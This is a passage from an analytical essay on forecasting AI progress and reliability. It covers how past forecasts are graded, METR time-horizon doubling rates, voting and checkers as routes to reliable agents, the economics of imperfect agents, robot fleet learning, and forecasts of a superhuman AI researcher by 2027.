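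Progress has been less even on messier tasks. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten predictions its writer had made in January for the end of the year. By mid-August, AI had beaten two Pokémon games and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, and the writer judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted. But no agent had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party. The writer adds that tasks easy to specify, and so easy to make predictions about, are also easier for AI.

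### Why the scores are hard to trust

Most of these forecasters grade their own forecasts, and honest people can reach very different results from the same facts. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares how fast each measure moved with the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Progress was 58 to 66% of the predicted pace when the group averaged by category, 75% when it averaged the 15 individual predictions, and 84% when it took their median. The group preferred the category average because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power.

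How accurate a forecast looks also depends on which version is checked. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory that the forecasters' model implied, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory they had published, which contained an error. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall range to 70–90% after dropping some older predictions. The forecasters' dates for full automation of coding had moved later during 2025 and earlier again in April, as FutureSearch recounts. Revising dates in response to evidence is reasonable, but it lets critics and admirers quote different ones.

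Other forecasts can be wrong only if something happens sooner than predicted. Of the 18 predictions about cars in Brooks's current list, 17 say only that something will not happen before a certain year, or in his lifetime. He expects to mark his predictions about people on Mars as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036, though he now thinks they were wildly optimistic. The remaining car prediction is that a major city will close a large area to human drivers by 2031, and he considers that one in grave danger.

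"Not before" predictions can still be wrong, as Waymo showed. They were also informative in 2018, when executives were promising driverless cars within a few years. A fair score would give Brooks credit for contradicting those executives and take some away when a technology arrives decades after his date.

A forecast with a deadline can still be hard to judge if its terms are vague. In January 2025 Brooks thought that unless Waymo grew enough within two years to bring profit in sight, large-scale use of cars with remote help would be dead for at least a decade or two. Waymo has grown a great deal since then but has also lost access to California's freeways. The two years end next month, and whether Waymo has met the condition will depend on what "in sight" means.

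Forecasters sometimes avoid disputes over definitions by naming a judge. One question in the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In another survey, AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the survey's panel agrees that it has. Both questions will have clear answers, but those answers will partly reflect the judges' opinions.

Graders also judge some forecasts before they come due. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* called this his clearest miss because the best figure was $60 billion. A reader objected that it was not yet April and that being off by less than a factor of two was not so bad.

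The predictions people remember are a poor sample of those made. Brooks's chart collects confident promises about driverless cars, a field in which many failed, while few people recall that Waymo opened in Austin and Atlanta on schedule. A complete list avoids this problem. State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But even a complete list doesn't show how bold the forecasts were, so someone who predicted only near-certainties would score higher while telling readers less.

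AGI has not happened, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it. The usual substitute is accuracy on nearer-term questions, but the 2022 tournament gives little reason to rely on it, because participants' accuracy on the short-term questions bore almost no relation to how dangerous they thought the coming decades would be.

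## The case that the remaining distance is short

With no track record to go on, people who think dependable AI is close argue mostly from how fast today's systems are improving and how good they need to be. No single author makes the whole case. Assembled from forecasters, engineers and robot makers, it has five premises:

1. Performance improves exponentially, so even a large gap closes within a few years.
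2. AI only has to match a human worker, and human workers make mistakes.
3. Engineers can build a reliable whole out of unreliable parts.
4. Imperfect systems already earn money where checking is cheap, and the money pays for better ones.
5. Robots in use gather the data that improves them.

### How long five doublings take

Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes, whereas benchmark scores imply about nine hours. That 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues reported for METR's latest tests. Agents would then finish real nine-hour tasks 80% of the time by the spring of 2028. Naam grants that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings, but doubts that agents are improving as fast on real work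 as on the benchmark.

The answer changes a great deal with the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time for a 33-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's tests, November 2026 | 18 months |
| 5 months | 50% horizon on work delegated at OpenAI, March to October 2026 | 25 months |
| 7 months | METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 | 35 months |
| 19 months | 80% horizon on the same OpenAI work | About 8 years |

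The eight-year figure comes from the curve through OpenAI's success rates, on which the 80% horizon rose only from 12.7 to 16.4 minutes. It is very sensitive to the October horizon. Two more minutes would shorten the wait to about five and a half years, and two fewer would lengthen it to 16. The 25-month figure uses the same data but is less sensitive, because one of the October success rates was already close to 50%. Exponential growth at work therefore looks real for people who can use an agent that fails half the time, but seven months of data are too few to establish it for anyone who needs 80% success, let alone 99%.

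If agents improved at the same rate at work as in tests, their performance at work would always trail their test results by a factor of 33. That gap would amount to a constant delay of 18 months, which few people would mind. The delay would grow only if performance at work improved more slowly than test results.

The benchmark trend could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, expected it to do so in 2026 or 2027. Developers had started reinforcement learning from a small base, so they could increase the computing used for it much faster than their total budgets grew. Once it took up a large share of the budget, they would no longer be able to do this, and horizons would go back to doubling every seven months. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three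 of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

It is also unclear what length of task AI would have to handle before a company could do without its programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. In August the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* listed this among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. An agent that finishes nine-hour tasks 80% of the time still fails at one in five, and each failure wastes about a day's work.

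### Human workers as the standard

METR's thresholds of 50% and 80% don't come from human performance, and the people it hired often failed its longest tasks too. One proposal is therefore to measure the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's testers. METR recorded the testers' failures, so the curve it fits to a model's results can also be fitted to theirs. The human-relative horizon is the task length at which the two curves cross, t = 2^((α − αₕ)/(β − βₕ)), where α and β are the intercept and slope of the model's curve and αₕ and βₕ are those of the testers' curve. Up to early 2026, models typically did better than people on short tasks and worse on long ones. On METR's older task set, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but matched the testers up to about 4.5 hours. Human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with seven months for METR's own measure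 over the same period.

The formula is unstable because it divides by the difference between two slopes. When the slopes are almost equal, a small change in either one greatly shifts the point where the curves cross. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, more than 800,000 years. It falls to 36 minutes assuming that better-motivated people would have succeeded about twice as often on METR's longest tasks.

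In an invented example of this, the model has α = 3 and β = 0.40, and people have αₕ = 2.5 and βₕ = 0.38. The difference in α is 0.5 and the difference in β is 0.02. Dividing the first by the second gives 25, so the curves cross at 2²⁵ minutes, or about 64 years. These people finish 29% of eight-hour tasks. If they tried harder and finished 46%, βₕ would be 0.30, and the curves would cross at 2⁵ minutes, or about half an hour.

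The proposal does not take the 444 billion minutes literally and concludes that METR needs better human data. METR had already played down its testers' success rates because it hadn't given them good enough reasons to persist. Extended to month-long tasks, the testers' curve gives a success rate of about 3%, yet companies regularly finish month-long projects. In the proposal, the projected date at which models overtake people on tasks of every length changed less than the horizon did, moving only from early to late 2026 with the stronger testers. That date is a better argument for optimism than the horizon, but it still relies on extending a curve far past the tasks anyone attempted.

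Comparing machines with people works better for jobs that thousands of people do every day. Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Xiaomi's robot feeds nuts to a production line with a success rate within a percentage point of a person's. In both cases someone had measured the human error rate, and it proved reachable.

But two workers with the same error rate aren't interchangeable. A clerk who doesn't understand a refund request can ask the person at the next desk. Clerks also differ in their habits, whereas copies of an agent share blind spots, so one misreading of a policy can reach thousands of customers before anybody notices.

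### Three attempts and a vote

An airliner carries several flight computers so that one can fail without bringing down the plane. A company can do something similar with an agent by running it three times and taking the majority answer. If each attempt is right 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the majority is right when all three attempts are right or exactly two are:

- 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

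By this arithmetic, a company could reach 99.1% reliability with five attempts. That would take five times the computing, which costs little for a short question.

However, the attempts come from the same model reading the same instructions. Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and half of its errors are on questions it always gets wrong, perhaps because it misunderstands the returns policy. Then voting can't raise its accuracy above 95%, however many attempts it makes.

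| Errors shared by all attempts | One attempt | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Half | 90% | 94.2% | 94.9% |
| All | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Real agents seem to repeat many of their errors across attempts. In MacAgentBench, the best set-up failed all four tries on 14.8% of tasks, and voting could not have fixed those failures. Voting also lowers accuracy on questions that an agent usually gets wrong. If an agent is right 30% of the time, a majority vote of three attempts is right only 21.6% of the time.

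Using models from different companies should help, but their errors won't be fully independent because the models were trained on much of the same internet text. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as refund amounts. Three agents' versions of a report will all differ, so a program can't simply pick the most common one.

For work like that, a company can have a checker reject bad attempts and let the agent try again. With a perfect checker, three independent attempts, each with a 90% chance of success, would produce a correct answer 99.9% of the time. An imperfect checker might accept every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. If an agent with success rate q tries until an answer passes, that answer is right with probability q / (q + (1 − q) f). For a 90% agent, that is 98.9% if the checker accepts a tenth of the wrong answers and 94.7% if it accepts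 half.

The proof checker Lean misses practically no errors, but ordinary software tests miss more. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real programming tasks and found that its code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but tests still miss errors because a test can only catch what its author thought of.

### When an unreliable agent pays

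An agent can be worth having long before it is dependable. A simple rule gives the gain from handing it a task:

- gain = q × V − C − (1 − q) × R

V is the value of the finished task, C is the cost of running the agent and checking its work, and R is the cost of repairing a failure.

Suppose a researcher gives an agent an analysis that would take three hours and is worth $300. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks that long. If running the agent and checking its work costs $60, and cleaning up a failed attempt costs $20, the company gains an average of $138 − $60 − $10.80, or about $67 per task, even though the agent fails more often than not.

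Suppose an airline's agent changes bookings with nobody checking, and is right 95% of the time. Each correct change saves $3 of staff time, and each wrong one costs $100 to fix. On average, the airline saves $2.85 and spends $5 per booking, a net loss of $2.15, even though this agent is twice as reliable as the first. It would break even at a success rate of 97.1%, or 99.7% if each mistake cost $1,000. Roughly, if mistakes cost ten times as much, the agent must make a tenth as many to break even.

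One reader of *METR Time Horizons* drew the same distinction, arguing that users need a higher success rate when results are hard to verify or failures have serious consequences. Software results are relatively easy to verify and failures are usually less serious, while the opposite is true of military operations. The reader put many jobs somewhere in between.

The heaviest users of agents value them highly. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing in one question and 40% of its staff in another. The top tenth of users go through at least $23,000 worth of agent time a day at list prices. TechRadar reports that testing an experimental tool now takes one day instead of several.

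Gains in speed overstate the benefit, however. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR found reasons to suspect that even those answers were too high. Someone who produces three analyses in the time of one will often find that the second and third add little value.

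Sales figures are harder to dispute. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate early in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing, which makes better models. But customers could be spending it all on tasks that are easy to check, so the revenue is weak evidence that agents will soon be ready for tasks that are hard to check.

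### What robots learn at work

Robots don't have as much training data as the internet provides for language models, and optimists expect the robots themselves to supply it. William Shi, who heads AgiBot's European operations, told the Economist that the more robots his company sells, the more data they gather. A robot whose software isn't ready can work under remote control while it learns. According to the article, which the Hindustan Times carried, remote operation might pay for itself on some jobs, and delivery companies already use workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of partly autonomous vehicles. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

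A large fleet would encounter rare events. If the roughly 2,900 humanoids that went into manufacturing in the first half of 2026 each worked one shift a day for a year, at 90 loading cycles an hour, they would complete more than 450 million cycles. A mishap that happens once in a million cycles would occur about 450 times. Nvidia's GR00T 2 learned many tasks from five demonstrations, so 450 examples should be plenty.

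That calculation treats the robots as one fleet, but they have different bodies and belong to competing makers, whose customers may not want cameras sending footage out of the factory. Somebody also has to notice each mishap and record what the robot should have done.

Repetitive data is another problem. Asimov, a startup that collects data by cleaning people's homes, does the first three-hour clean free and charges from $10 an hour for later ones. The Economist infers that data from a second visit to the same kitchen is less valuable than data from a first visit to a new one. Most humanoids with jobs repeat one or two movements at the same station, so they learn very little from their millionth cycle. Robots in homes would see far more variety, but they need to be fairly competent before many people will let them in.

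Waymo is the best test so far of learning from a fleet, and its results support both sides. Its cars have a strong safety record, but they drove into closed freeway lanes again after a software update meant to prevent this.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI until 2022, gave the main counter-argument in a 2025 interview. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine of reliability, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the last. He called this the "march of nines" and recalled that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in roughly five years.

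A constant amount of work per nine means exponential improvement, though people often quote the phrase against exponential forecasts. If a team works at a steady pace and each nine takes a year, its failure rate drops tenfold every year. The two sides disagree about how long a nine takes and whether that time stays constant.

METR's curve gives one answer. Each doubling of the time horizon adds β to a model's log-odds of success on any given task. A nine, taken here as a tenfold rise in the odds of success, adds 2.3. With the β of 0.41 that fits Claude Opus 4.5, that takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the current rate. The same calculation works for other measurements:

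| Evidence | Time for each nine |
|---|---|
| Xiaomi's robot feeding nuts, 90.2% to 98% in four months | 5.5 months |
| OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours, 23% to 46% in seven months | 15 months |
| METR's tests, with 3.6-month doublings | 20 months |
| Brooks's rule of thumb, beyond 99.9% | 10 years |

At OpenAI's rate of improvement, its agents would finish 90% of those two-to-four-hour tasks in early 2028 and 99% in mid-2029. That is surprisingly soon, given how bad the 80% horizon looked in the earlier calculation.

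The two results conflict because the agents improved mostly on long tasks. On the curve through OpenAI's figures, success on 13-minute tasks rose only from 80% in March to about 83% in October, while measured success on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled. If the curve is right, something other than difficulty causes the failures on short tasks, perhaps unclear requests or broken tools, and better models may remove those failures slowly or not at all. Progress would then look exponential up to about 90% success and be much slower after that. But the curve includes no measurements of short tasks, so this is only a reason to measure them.

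Measuring success rates every month on a fixed sample of easy tasks, after removing any faulty ones, would settle much of the argument. The optimists would be right if failures kept falling tenfold in equal periods, and the sceptics would be right if each tenfold drop took twice as long as the one before. Showing a success rate above 99.9% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Humanity's First Exam, on which the best model still fails 7.6% of the time, could serve as an early version of such a test.

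Karpathy's rule is also stated in terms of work rather than years, so a company that could do twice as much work in a year would add nines twice as fast. The evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI may already be doing some of that work.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several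 times as it learned more.

Part of the result depends on models that only Anthropic's staff can use. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and that the trend did not otherwise change.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR adds that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster. However, growth seems to have sped up further very recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much models changed real work.

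Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's access depends on company policy, so critics doubt that it can act as a check on Anthropic. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

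AI's share of the speed-up is even less certain than the speed-up's size. METR guessed about 80%, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half. Companies use computing to run experiments as well as to train their final models, and if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Tripling labour alone speeds progress up 1.8 times, while tripling computing as well speeds it up three times. The role of computing matters for forecasts because a company can't multiply its chips as easily as it can copy an AI researcher. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

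### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project based its new forecast more on METR's report, published five days earlier, than on any other source. In it, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

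They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They had been moving toward earlier dates for months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

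They checked the 2027 date with several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in models' research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
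| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods draw on METR's report or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's index overstates progress, several of the dates would shift together. The forecasters also say that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

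The most common doubt is whether progress on tasks with clear answers carries over to other tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Witkin points out that in METR's original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. Those models are long out of date, but the problem may outlast them because, according to Understanding AI, the goals of real work often shift along the way and people may disagree about whether it was done well.

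The forecasters could answer that a superhuman researcher would be well suited to solving that problem. Such a system would need good judgement about which experiments to run, so by definition it could already handle tasks without an answer key. This reply is fair if the system arrives, but it isn't evidence that the system will arrive.

The forecast applies less to robots. Lifland and colleagues describe their AI, which would outperform experts, as able to automate all white-collar work, but that doesn't include loading parts or unpacking shoes. Better AI could design sturdier parts for robots that do such jobs, but somebody would still have to build and test them.
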